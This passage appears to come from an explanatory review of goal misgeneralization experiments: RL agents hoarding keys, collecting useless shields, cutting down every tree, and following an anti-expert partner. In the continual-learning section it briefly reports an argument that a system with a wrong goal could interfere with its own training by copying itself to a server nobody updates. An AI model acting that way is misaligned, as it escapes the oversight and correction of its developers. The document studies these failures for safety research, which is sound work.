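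The published description gives this reading some support. If the agent only occasionally spent the rest of an episode on the icons, it presumably opened the remaining chests in most episodes. The graph of returns is evidence against this reading. Opening chests late could hardly lower the return much on its own, so the agent must have left some chests unopened, unless the test mazes had fewer chests that it could open. Without the totals, it is hard to say which happened.

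The chests that the agent opened along the way do not help to decide between the two descriptions. A chest opens on contact, so an agent that sought only keys would still open any chest in its path. A better test is whether the agent goes to a chest some distance away when it holds keys and no more are left in the maze. Neither version of the paper reports how often it did.

Rohin Shah also commented on the post. He especially liked the CoinRun experiment because it showed particularly clearly that the agent had kept its capabilities but lost its objective. The evidence supports his more modest summary of the present experiment, that the agent collects too many keys when keys become common.

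### A version with known numbers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game along with their two cheese mazes, and their version removes some of these uncertainties. A typical training maze has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a typical test maze has 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open at most 3 chests in either, so a low return in the test mazes can't be due to a lower maximum. An episode ends when the agent has opened the maximum number of chests, or after 128 steps.

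The time limit increases the reward an agent can lose by hoarding keys. Discounting reduces a chest's value by at most about 12 percent within 128 steps, but an agent still collecting keys when time runs out gets nothing for the chests it has not opened.

The researchers varied the share of training mazes with plentiful keys. These are mostly distinguishing levels, because an agent that puts keys first makes long detours in them and opens chests late or not at all. With ordinary training, the agents did badly in the test mazes until the share reached about 10 percent, the same threshold as for the cheese in the corner. The agents trained for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the cheese mazes. At a share of 1 percent, an agent would have gone through more than 30,000 episodes with plentiful keys without learning to handle them properly.

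Walls sometimes cut off some of the keys or chests, so even a perfect agent would open fewer than 3 chests on average. To see what return was realistic, the researchers trained other agents only in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. This baseline partly serves the same purpose as Barnett's scripted chest-opener, since it shows how well an agent of the same kind can do in the test mazes when trained on mazes like them.

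These results also show that an agent can see the whole maze and still not learn the right policy. The agent receives five grids of yes-or-no values, marking the walls, the mouse, the chests, the keys in the maze and the keys it is carrying, so it has all the relevant information. Seeing the whole maze may make the right policy easier to discover, as the commenter on Barnett's proposal thought. But ordinary training did not reliably find the policy of going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, even though it may be easy to describe.

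Carried keys have their own grid, so the network's input also represents them differently from keys in the maze. The original game showed both as keys in the same image. Confusion between the icons for carried keys and the keys in the maze is therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure.

### Were the agents hoarding?

To show that the agents were still pursuing something, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed to score the proxy, which was easy for the corner and the dish but difficult here. A goal that rewards both keys and chests, with more weight on keys, would describe an agent that overvalues keys, but there is no obvious choice of weights. They instead used the average number of keys the agent carried during an episode. Since the agent could open at most 3 chests, carrying more than 3 keys suggested that it prioritized keys too much. Agents that did worse at opening chests tended to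 carry more keys.

We would expect this result from agents that hoard keys, but opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that fails to open chests for any reason will also have more keys left. In a maze with 10 keys, even an agent that wandered aimlessly would pick some up and keep them. A better measure would compare how far the agent went out of its way for surplus keys with how far it went for chests.

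The same agents did well in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, which shows that they had learned to navigate and use keys. But the baseline agents, trained only with plentiful keys, did not do well in those mazes. They may have learned to head for chests and rely on finding keys along the way. If so, each group had learned to look for whatever was scarce in its own training mazes. Alternatively, the unfamiliar mixture of objects may have made the baseline agents less competent, in which case some of the hoarders' poor performance could have the same cause.

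Barnett's scripted agents would help here too. The code library *jaxgmg* includes a version of the game and can find the shortest route between any two points in a maze, which is most of what a simple scripted agent needs to collect keys or open chests.

### Why one regret-based method did worse

Training on high-regret mazes largely prevented the failure in the cheese games but was less reliable in the keys game. The method that stores and slightly changes such mazes can estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average return from one of two values: the highest return any agent could get in the maze, or the highest return the agent has achieved there so far in training. With the second value, the method did worse than ordinary training.

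Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests. In a maze with 10 chests, an agent carrying a key will often open one by luck, so its best return so far soon becomes a fair estimate of the best possible return. With only 3 chests, lucky successes are rare. Suppose the best possible return in such a maze is 2.9, but the agent's best so far is 1 and its current average is 0.8. Its true regret is 2.1, but the estimated regret, its best return so far minus its current average, is 0.2. In a maze with plentiful chests, where the agent has once got 2.9 and now averages 2.4, the estimated regret is 0.5. The method would choose to train on the second maze, although the agent has much more to learn from the first.

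The method that only stores mazes used the same estimate but was less affected. Editing the stored mazes normally helps because it produces more mazes that the agent finds difficult. Here it seems to have produced more of the wrong kind because the estimates were misleading.

When the researchers calculated the highest possible return exactly, the method that changes mazes resisted the failure at every share of mazes they tried above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The exact calculation compares 21,600 possible sequences for each maze, which vary in which 3 of the 10 more common objects are used, the order in which the agent collects keys and opens chests, and when it switches between the two. A computer can check them all in a game of this size, but the researchers included the exact calculation to represent a better estimator than is currently available in practice.

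## Agents that keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone

In the keys game, the researchers caused the distribution shift by replacing mazes full of chests with mazes full of keys. An agent can also cause a shift by doing its job well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes this happening in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent collects shields because monsters are chasing it, and the shields destroy the monsters. Once the monsters are gone, the agent keeps collecting shields even though they are no longer useful.

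### What a shield is worth

The game takes place on a 14 by 14 grid, which at the start holds the agent, 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it is carrying, up to 10. An apple earns 1 point, and a shield earns nothing. If a monster reaches an agent with no shield, the agent loses 1 point and the monster can attack again on the next turn. If the agent has a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and one shield disappear.

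On each turn a monster has a 20 percent chance of moving twice, so it covers 1.2 squares a turn on average while the agent covers 1. On an endless grid, an agent could stay ahead of a single monster four squares behind it for about 20 turns. The agent has much less time with five monsters on a grid 14 squares wide.

Shah and colleagues show five consecutive steps from one episode:

| Step | What happens | Points | Shields held afterwards | Monsters left |
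|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Monsters attack the agent | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | They attack again | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | The monsters move twice, then the agent picks up a shield | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | The agent uses the shield to destroy a monster | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | The agent picks up another shield | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The agent lost 4 points in the first three of these steps. The shield it picked up at step 12 earned no points but got rid of one monster for good. If the agent had walked to an apple instead, it would have gained 1 point and might have lost it on the next turn.

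Suppose the last monster is gone, and there is an apple three steps to the left and a shield three steps to the right. Going left earns 1 point, while going right earns nothing, now or later, because there is no monster left for the shield to stop. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

### Short training and a long test

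The researchers trained three groups of 10 agents on this game, using different random seeds within each group. The groups trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and the researchers tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. The 25-step agents therefore had at least 120 million training episodes, so a lack of practice does not explain their failure. The researchers left out the best and worst agents in each group and ran each of the other 8 on 100 test episodes. They also ran an agent that moved at random.

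The curves showing what the agents collected over the 200 steps almost coincide for the 100-step and 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields at about the same rate as the random agent, which suggests that they took only the ones they happened to walk over. Shah and colleagues report that the 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, but do not quantify the difference.

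The 25-step agents' goal was only partly wrong. Several goals fit the short training episodes, ranging from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as the designers intended, to always preferring shields. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents in the middle of this range. These agents shifted somewhat towards apples, but less than the 200-step agents did. According to the paper's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, the 25-step agent does not switch completely to apples once all the monsters are gone, whereas the 100-step agent switches almost entirely.

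The curves are averages, so they leave some doubt about what each agent did. If the average lies halfway between two goals, all 8 agents may have partly pursued the wrong goal, or some may have pursued it entirely and the rest not at all. A monster may also have survived until late in some episodes, which would have kept shields useful. The website's description suggests that individual agents partly pursued the wrong goal, but it accompanies videos that the researchers chose as illustrations (they also posted randomly selected ones). Counting the shields each agent collected after the last monster disappeared would be clearer.

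### Running longer is the distribution shift

The Monster Gridworld test differs from training only in the length of the episode, whereas the CoinRun test puts the coin in a different place. The rules, rewards and starting numbers of monsters, shields and apples are the same as in training.

There are almost always monsters on the grid during the first 25 steps. After that, trained agents have often destroyed them all, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes faces a situation it hardly ever met in training. It reaches this situation because it succeeded at collecting shields. An agent too clumsy to pick up shields would still have monsters after it, and should still try to collect shields.

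If someone had tested the 25-step agents only on new 25-step episodes, they would probably have found nothing wrong. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have the problem because they regularly experienced a grid without monsters.

Late in the test, the monsters are gone and a 25-step agent is playing a longer episode than any it played in training. The length alone might affect its behavior if the network has a memory, as the group's CoinRun network did, because the memory would have been running for longer than it ever did in training. The 100-step agents are some evidence against this explanation, since they played for twice as long as in training and still behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. But the 25-step agents played for eight times as long as in training. A more direct check would be to start a 25-step agent on a grid with no monsters and see whether it goes for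 shields in the first 25 steps.

### How a worthless object becomes a target

The agents, trained with the model-free method V-MPO, learned to seek shields even though picking one up earned no points. When monsters were close, an agent that picked up a shield went on to lose fewer points than one that did not, so training strengthened the moves that led to shields.

Training could also have taught the agents to stop seeking shields when there are no monsters, since they can see the whole grid. Shah and colleagues point out that the agents had the information to tell the two goals apart, because they got points for apples and none for shields. But in 25-step training episodes they rarely had a chance to learn to stop, and continuing to seek shields lost them very few points.

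Suppose a 25-step agent destroys all the monsters in 1 episode out of 50, with five steps left, and uses those steps to get a shield instead of an apple. It loses 1 point every 50 episodes, or 0.02 points per episode on average. Losing 1 point to a monster in every episode would be a loss 50 times as large, so training pushes the agent much harder to get shields in time than to stop collecting them.

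The reasoning behind Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem on rare distinguishing levels also applies here. Their levels differ in layout, whereas in Monster Gridworld the relevant difference is episode length. The same starting grid barely distinguishes the two goals over 25 steps but clearly distinguishes them over 200.

This explains why the agents could learn the wrong goal, but other goals would also have worked in training. In the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suggest one such goal, "collect exactly 5 shields, then apples". An agent with that goal would also have done fairly well in the long test, since there are only five monsters to destroy.

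StefanHex and Julian_R suspect that the agents learned something closer to "collect shields and apples" because it is simpler. They reason that a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more weight settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. They did not test this. A commenter on the post thought the order in which an agent learns things might matter more. In this game, an agent that has already learned to go to shields whenever it sees them does well in nearly every training episode, so it has little to gain from learning when to stop.

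Some evidence from mazes suggests that order can matter. Brown and Young found that when an agent's two training targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could considerably change its final preferences. But they switched the target halfway through, while the rewards in Monster Gridworld stayed the same throughout, so the comparison is loose. The Monster Gridworld results fit both explanations, though they do suggest that the agents had learned part of the exception, since the agents turned to apples to some extent.

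The 25-step agents treated a means partly as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the same confusion in cases where the reward function itself mistakenly rewards the means. They prove that in a small example, even a slight reward for the means can make an agent stay with it forever and get the worst possible result. In that example, the agent can only rarely return to its intended goal but can stay with the means indefinitely. Apples in Monster Gridworld are probably about as easy to reach as shields, which may be one reason the 25-step agents' mistake was fairly mild.

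### How the researchers built the example

Rohin Shah said the researchers had to adjust Monster Gridworld quite a bit before they got a fairly clean result. They had known from the beginning that they wanted to show an agent that needed shields in short training episodes and kept collecting them in longer ones, when it should have been collecting apples. Shah was replying to Maximilian Kaufmann, who had asked on a forum how much "coaxing" the group's examples of goal misgeneralization had taken. Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

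In one early version, the agents ran around the grid to avoid the monsters and did not pick up shields. The researchers then made the monsters faster than the agents, which is why monsters sometimes move twice.

Another problem was that the agents seemed to move somewhat randomly. Shah described this as a failure to learn competent path planning. He did not remember the cause exactly, but thought there might have been so many apples and shields that an agent gained little by choosing its path well. If so, the researchers had probably fixed it by using fewer of them or a larger grid.

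Even aimless wandering would work quite well if the grid held enough objects. In the final version, the grid has 196 squares and starts with a total of 10 apples and shields. If that number stayed constant, an agent that visited 25 different squares at random would come across roughly 1.3 of them. With 50 objects, it would come across roughly 6. "Path planning" here describes how efficiently the agents walked, not planning in the stricter sense.

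The researchers adjusted the game until the failure they were looking for appeared, so the result provides little evidence of how often such failures happen on their own. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their designed examples in general. The failure also depended on the agents needing shields. In the early version, the agents could escape by running, so they did not learn to collect shields and had no such habit to carry over into the longer episodes.

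The adjustments do much less to weaken the evidence that the 25-step agents had a partly wrong goal, because all three groups trained in the same final version of the game. If its design alone made agents collect too many shields, the 100-step and 200-step agents should have done so too.

Removing the random movement strengthened the evidence that the agents preferred shields. An agent that moves randomly will step on some shields by accident. The 25-step agents could walk to the objects they needed, so the extra shields they collected were less likely to be accidental.

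## Agents that cut down every tree while still learning

The Monster Gridworld agents that trained on short episodes caused their own distribution shift after training had ended, so they could not adjust. An agent that kept learning might notice such a shift and correct itself. Shah and colleagues built another game, Tree Gridworld, in which the agent never stops learning. The agent got better at chopping trees until it had cut down every tree in most copies of the game. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing.

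### How the trees grow back

The game starts with the agent and 10 trees on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent sees the whole grid and gets 1 point for each tree it chops. Chopping a tree removes it. The game has no episodes or resets, so the effects of the agent's chopping persist.

Whenever there are fewer than 10 trees, a new one may appear on a random empty square. The chance of this at each step is

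r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

Here n is the number of trees standing, and its maximum, n_max, is 10. Shah and colleagues set r_max to 0.3 and r_min to 0.000001. r_min only matters when no trees are standing, because log(1 + n) is then zero.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
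| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

In the long run, the agent cannot chop more trees than grow. It can earn about 0.29 points per step if it keeps about nine trees standing, but only about 0.087 if it keeps one. It doesn't have to keep exactly nine, because growth slows only slightly as the forest shrinks from nine trees to six.

Chopping the last tree earns 1 point but leaves the agent waiting a million steps, on average, for another tree. An agent that always left one tree standing and chopped only the extra ones would earn roughly 87,000 points in that time.

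An agent that chops as fast as it can will probably empty the grid. With nine trees scattered over 100 squares, the nearest is typically two or three steps away, so the agent chops faster than the trees grow back. As the trees thin out, the walks get longer, but regrowth slows too. Suppose one tree is left, seven steps away, which is about the average distance between two squares on this grid. If the agent goes straight to it, the chance that no other tree appears before it arrives, so that chopping the last one empties the grid, is 0.913⁷, or about 53 percent.

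Apples regrow by a similar rule in a game from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others are nearby, and a patch with no apples left stays empty. A lone agent therefore has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. Tree Gridworld never ends, so this exception doesn't apply there.

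### From clumsiness to deforestation and back

The number of trees an agent chops depends on how many there are, as well as on how actively it goes after them. To measure the second part, Shah and colleagues took the policy at various points in training and ran it in a separate test of 200 steps. The test starts with n trees in random places, and a new tree replaces each chopped one immediately, so n stays the same. They compared the policy with a random one and with a greedy one that always goes for trees, and defined its affinity for trees as

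affinity = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

For example, if the random policy chops 10 trees, the greedy policy 60 and the agent's policy 35, the affinity is 25/50, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the agent chops no more than the random policy, and 1 means it chops as fast as the greedy policy. The researchers ran each policy 100 times for every number of trees from 1 to 10.

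A low affinity can mean that the agent is bad at chopping or that it is choosing not to chop. The two are easier to tell apart when affinity is low with few trees and high with many, because then the agent clearly can chop. The test is approximate, since an agent that chops nearby trees first will usually find the remaining ones farther away than in a random layout.

Shah and colleagues mark four points in the run, A to D. At point A, the agent has not yet learned to chop trees well. It moves at random, and even a full grid has a tree on only one square in ten, so it chops trees more slowly than they grow back. The grid is therefore usually full.

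The agent then learns to chop, and its reward rises to a peak just before point B. By point B it has a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three are left. Most of the grids lose all their trees, and the reward falls almost to zero.

By point C, the agent has almost no affinity for trees when one to three remain, and both the forest and the reward are recovering. At point D, affinity is close to zero when there are one to six trees and rises sharply from seven on. The grids now usually have six to nine trees, enough for new ones to appear at more than 80 percent of the maximum rate.

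The researchers trained a single policy on 256 copies of the game at once, which helps explain how the agent recovers. An empty grid stays empty for a million steps on average, but if all 256 copies were empty, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. Some copies may also have kept a few trees throughout. The agent could then learn from copies where it happened to leave a tree alone long enough for others to grow. With only one copy, it would have had far fewer chances to do so.

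In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum respawn chance to zero. The agent again cut down all the trees, and this time it never recovered. Once no copy has any trees left, every action earns zero reward, so the learning algorithm keeps running but has no basis for favouring one action over another.

### Training and test for an agent that never stops learning

In the earlier cases, the researchers trained an agent, fixed its weights and then tested it. In Tree Gridworld, the agent keeps learning, so Shah and colleagues treat everything it has experienced up to a given step as its training and what it does next as a test. The test situation then becomes part of the training for the following step.

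Just before the trees run out, the agent has trained mostly on full or nearly full grids. On those grids, chopping quickly and chopping sustainably have almost the same consequences, especially for an agent that is not yet good at chopping, but the consequences differ greatly when few trees are left. This resembles the shift from non-distinguishing to distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, except that here the agent causes the shift itself by chopping.

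Evan Hubinger has argued that continual learning makes little difference to the risk, because a system always acts on what it has learned so far, and learning from the result comes too late to prevent that action. In the discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, Rohin Shah's group adds that a wrong goal could lead a system to interfere with its own training, for example by copying itself to a server where nobody updates it. Tree Gridworld is a much simpler case, because the agent only has to use up the trees it would need to learn from.

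Continual learning helps when a mistake is reversible. The agent in the main experiment eventually learned to chop sustainably, which it could not have done with fixed weights. But continual learning cannot guarantee that the agent learns in time. If the minimum respawn chance is zero, the trees never grow back once the agent has cut them all down, so learning after that point does not help.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially have to try every possible behaviour, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. They instead let the agent ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, they prove that both the agent's total regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than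 the time it spends acting, so it can become nearly self-sufficient without making every mistake itself. In Tree Gridworld, a mentor could tell the agent to leave the last tree alone before the agent had ever seen an empty grid.

The same question arises for language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers have usually fixed a model's weights before release and updated them in separate rounds, so the model does not learn during use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that if language model agents kept learning at work, their goals could drift towards whatever their jobs reward, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. In Tree Gridworld, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout and continued learning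 eventually improved the agent's behaviour.

### A wrong goal, a short horizon or an unfinished lesson?

One commenter in the discussion with Shah's group thought that Tree Gridworld showed a capability failure. The agent was a simple learner that had to make the mistake once to learn from it, and it eventually did what the designers wanted. A more sophisticated system might have foreseen and avoided the mistake.

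Both definitions of goal misgeneralization concern what an agent does in a new situation before learning from it, so the agent's recovery is a weak argument against using the term here. A CoinRun agent would probably also learn to get the coin if its training continued on levels with the coin in random places.

A stronger objection is that the two goals are so similar. The coin and the end of the level in CoinRun are different things, but both goals in Tree Gridworld involve getting trees. The intended goal is to chop them sustainably and the supposed wrong goal is to chop them as fast as possible, so the two differ mainly in time horizon. An agent that optimized only for the next few steps would behave much like one with the wrong goal.

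The designers could have caused this by making the agent discount future rewards too heavily. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the best policy in a similar problem, harvesting a renewable resource, depends on the discount factor. If future rewards count for very little, using up the resource can be the best policy.

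Heavy discounting of future rewards does not seem to explain why the agents cut down every tree. Shah and colleagues based their training on the Atari settings in *V-MPO* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, which use a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.997, depending on the version. With a factor of 0.99, always leaving one tree, which yields a steady 0.087 points per step, is worth 0.087/(1 − 0.99), or about 8.7 points now. Chopping the last tree is worth 1 point and almost nothing afterwards. If we ignore the time spent walking, chopping it would be the better choice only with a factor below about 0.92.

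Both the reward and the discount factor favoured leaving some trees standing, but the agent acted short-sightedly because it had not yet learned how much this would increase its future reward. Its critic, the part of the network that estimates future returns, had been trained on few nearly empty grids, so it probably based its estimates for them on fuller grids, where chopping one more tree does little harm.

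The agent cuts down every tree before it has finished learning, but the agents in most of the other cases haven't finished learning either. For example, an agent that has never seen a coin away from the wall still has more to learn about coins. Whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent does with the skills it has already learned.

Shah and colleagues argue that the agent's early experience fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. Until the first peak in reward, the agent was so bad at chopping trees that improving always increased its reward. Around point B, its behaviour was close enough to the fast end of this range to destroy the forest, but Shah and colleagues do not claim that its goal was to chop as fast as possible.

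This fits the results well, but it leaves two of their conditions in some doubt. One is that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal, which they provisionally define as needing only a little further training to learn the task, compared with learning it from scratch. The agent at point B could already find and chop trees, so it probably only needed to learn when to stop. But it took a long time to recover, and we can't tell from the run how much of that time it spent learning and how much waiting for trees. One could find out by giving the same agent full grids again and comparing how quickly it and an untrained agent learned when to stop.

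Shah and colleagues also want a goal that the agent achieves nearly as well as possible. If the goal at point B was to chop as fast as possible, affinity should have been close to 1 however many trees there were, but they describe it only as non-trivial with one to three trees. An intermediate goal fits better, but a goal that vague is also easier to fit to almost any behaviour.

The useful evidence about the agent's goal comes from the short time when a few trees are left and the agent still goes after them. The period after the trees are gone adds little evidence, because an agent on an empty grid cannot chop anything, whatever its goal.

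### Other agents that used up what they needed

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents in an apple-picking game with similar regrowth. When 12 agents shared an orchard, they went through much the same stages as the agent in Tree Gridworld. At first they wandered and left plenty of apples to grow back. After about 900 episodes they had become good enough at picking apples to strip the orchard, and at the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random. They later recovered, partly by learning to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps, so that fewer agents were picking at any one time.

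The agent in Tree Gridworld reduced its own long-term reward by cutting down every tree. Each grid has only one agent, so the agent could not lose a tree to a rival. In a shared orchard, by contrast, each agent has a reason to take an apple before someone else does.

Perolat and colleagues also trained an agent alone. Its returns rose steadily, and it learned to pick apples at a nearly ideal, sustainable rate, without the collapse seen in the group. One likely reason is that the orchard was restored after every 1,000-step episode. An agent that picked too many apples lost at most the rest of that episode before getting a full orchard again. The two experiments also used different training methods and maps, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the resets mattered.

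Learning without resets is generally difficult. In *Jelly Bean World* (2020), agents in a never-ending world learned well for about a million steps, then did worse and eventually got stuck without collecting any reward. A collapse in reward in a never-ending game is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal. The affinity measurements in Tree Gridworld are more informative because they show the agent still sought trees when few were left.

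Rohin Shah recalled that his group had this difficulty too. They originally planned a never-ending version of Monster Gridworld but could not find an algorithm that worked, and the agent typically did not even learn to collect shields. After working on this for quite a while, they removed the shields, which turned the game into Tree Gridworld. The agent then began to learn, and the result needed only a little adjustment.

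### One published run

The published graphs come from a single run that Shah and colleagues picked at random. They report that runs with other random seeds showed the same pattern, but they do not say how many of these runs there were or how long each took to recover.

Only the runs with other seeds provide independent evidence that the result is reproducible. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that it is reproducible because the researchers ran 256 instances, but these were copies of the game within one run. They shared a policy, so if the policy went wrong, it went wrong in all of them.

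The post also describes the agent as first learning a simple behaviour, chopping trees however many there are, and later a more complicated one. The affinity measurements support this order, but they do not show that the agent chopped indiscriminately because doing so was simpler. Indiscriminate chopping also earned more reward while the agent was still clumsy.

Shah and colleagues did not release their code. In *Treechop*, Andrews (2024) rebuilt the game from the paper's description, with more detailed graphics in the style of Procgen. The fuller account, *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, describes an early training run of about 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, the method Langosco and colleagues used. The agent was beginning to chop trees, but Andrews had not yet reproduced the deforestation or built the affinity test. A full attempt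 would have taken an estimated 30 hours on a rented GPU and cost about £45.

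## A 3D agent that follows a partner who is always wrong

An agent that relies on a partner does well only as long as the partner is right. Researchers at DeepMind trained an agent to navigate a three-dimensional landscape alongside a partner that always knew the right route. When Shah's group replaced this partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points.

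The agent's makers wanted it to learn by watching others, which they call cultural transmission, and did not set out to produce goal misgeneralization. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues described the agent in a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and later published a journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). In the discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah said that this example involved "no coaxing at all", whereas his group had adjusted Monster Gridworld quite a bit.

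### Coloured spheres in a hidden order

Each episode in the GoalCycle3D world takes place on a square of bumpy ground with obstacles to walk around or jump over and several large coloured spheres. The agent earns points by repeatedly entering the spheres in a particular order. The order and the positions are random, and nothing in the landscape reveals the order. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the game as a gridworld.

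The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for a correct sphere, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and earns nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. After a mistake, the agent carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. It earns the same points for following the route in either direction.

With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 2/24, or 1 in 12, for five spheres. After the first sphere, two of the other four are correct second stops, because the agent may go either way round. Then one of the remaining three is correct, followed by one of the last two, so the chance of getting them all right is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

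In training, the agent's partner is the expert bot, a simple program that is given the correct order for visiting the spheres. On flat ground measuring 32 by 32 metres, with five spheres, the bot averaged 23.5 points. An agent that follows it closely can earn nearly as much without guessing the order.

Agents trained without a partner never worked out the order and learned to avoid the spheres. *Goal cycle environments*, a page about the original gridworld, describes novices doing the same when the penalty for a wrong step is large.

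An agent that could remember its mistakes would still benefit from exploring. Five spheres make ten pairs, and only five of those pairs are neighbours on the route. Unless the agent turns back, each penalty shows that two spheres are not neighbours, so it needs to make no more than five mistakes. If it moved as fast as the expert and entered 23 spheres, it would get at least 18 right and at most 5 wrong, scoring at least 13 points. That is well below the score from copying, but far better than staying away from the spheres.

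### How the agent learned to copy

The agent, MEDAL-ADR, is named after the components of its training and learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It senses its surroundings with a 14 by 14 grid of rays, much like a laser scanner. Each ray gives the distance to the first thing it hits and that thing's type, plus its colour if it is a sphere. The network also receives the reward from the previous step and has a memory of 512 numbers that it updates during the episode.

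During training, the expert bot appeared and disappeared at random within an episode, which gave the agent a reason to remember the route. Bhoopchand and colleagues compared this agent with one trained with a bot that was always visible, and that second agent could not keep going once the bot left.

Training also used an attention loss, which taught the network to predict where the partner was relative to the agent. This loss did not reward the agent for being close to the partner, so Shah's group could still say that the reward was correct. But when the researchers removed this loss, the agent ignored the partner and scored nothing, so the reward alone was not enough to teach it to follow.

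The last ingredient made the worlds gradually larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agent improved. The researchers judged improvement by how much the agent gained from its partner, rather than by its score. Let E be the expert's score, and let A_full, A_half and A_solo be the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. The measure is

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

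If the expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. An agent that scores just as well alone has a CT of 0, however high its score. The training procedure widened the range of worlds when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75.

The researchers did this because a similar agent, trained in a small, flat world with four spheres and no increase in difficulty, went through four stages. It wandered, then learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the expert. In the last stage it tried different orders, found the right one and collected points faster than the expert bot, which wastes time by passing through the centre of each sphere when touching it is enough.

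The team avoided that last stage in later training. According to the preprint, they wanted to study copying, so the worlds had to stay hard enough that learning from the partner worked better than acting independently. The team therefore designed the training to keep the agent dependent on a good partner, though nobody designed the agent to follow a bad one.

### Repeating the route alone

MEDAL-ADR learned to follow the expert, remember the route and repeat it alone. To test its memory, the researchers ran long episodes divided into ten periods of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The agent kept scoring well for several periods after the expert had left, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also do this after watching a recording of a human player, although it had never seen one in training.

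The researchers also checked that the agent was using what the partner showed it. Each route has two equally good directions, and the expert demonstrated one of them. In 1,000 trials, whenever the agent completed a correct circuit, it went in the direction it had seen.

It is less clear whether the agent remembers the order of the colours or just a path through the landscape. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembers the order should go to the new positions, whereas one that remembers a path should go to the old ones.

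### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with three kinds of partner: the usual expert, one that moved at random, and an anti-expert that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. The partners no longer disappeared during an episode.

The agent scored about as well as the expert when paired with it, so having a partner present all the time did not hurt its score. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy. An agent that acts randomly or does nothing usually ends up with 0 or 1 point. Following a random partner should hurt the score much less than following the anti-expert, since a partner that moves randomly is unlikely to enter many spheres.

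The anti-expert is a particularly bad partner because it is so efficient. If it entered 23 spheres in an episode and the agent kept up, the agent would gain 1 point for the first and lose 1 for each of the other 22, ending on −21. These scores are illustrative, not measured, but they show how an agent can do much worse than one that stands still.

Shah and colleagues also posted randomly picked videos of the agent with each of these two partners. The agent still gets around the obstacles and reaches sphere after sphere, so it has kept its ability to navigate.

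The researchers also flipped the agent's observations vertically. In the example they show, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This capability failure does much less harm than following the anti-expert, because the stuck agent stops losing points by entering wrong spheres.

The agent's makers had already seen something similar. They plotted its path in single episodes with different demonstrations:

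| What the partner did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Was absent throughout | Failed to solve the task |
| Showed a correct route, then disappeared | Repeated the correct route alone |
| Showed a wrong route, then disappeared | Repeated the wrong route alone |
| Showed a correct route, then switched to a wrong one | Followed the partner onto the wrong route |

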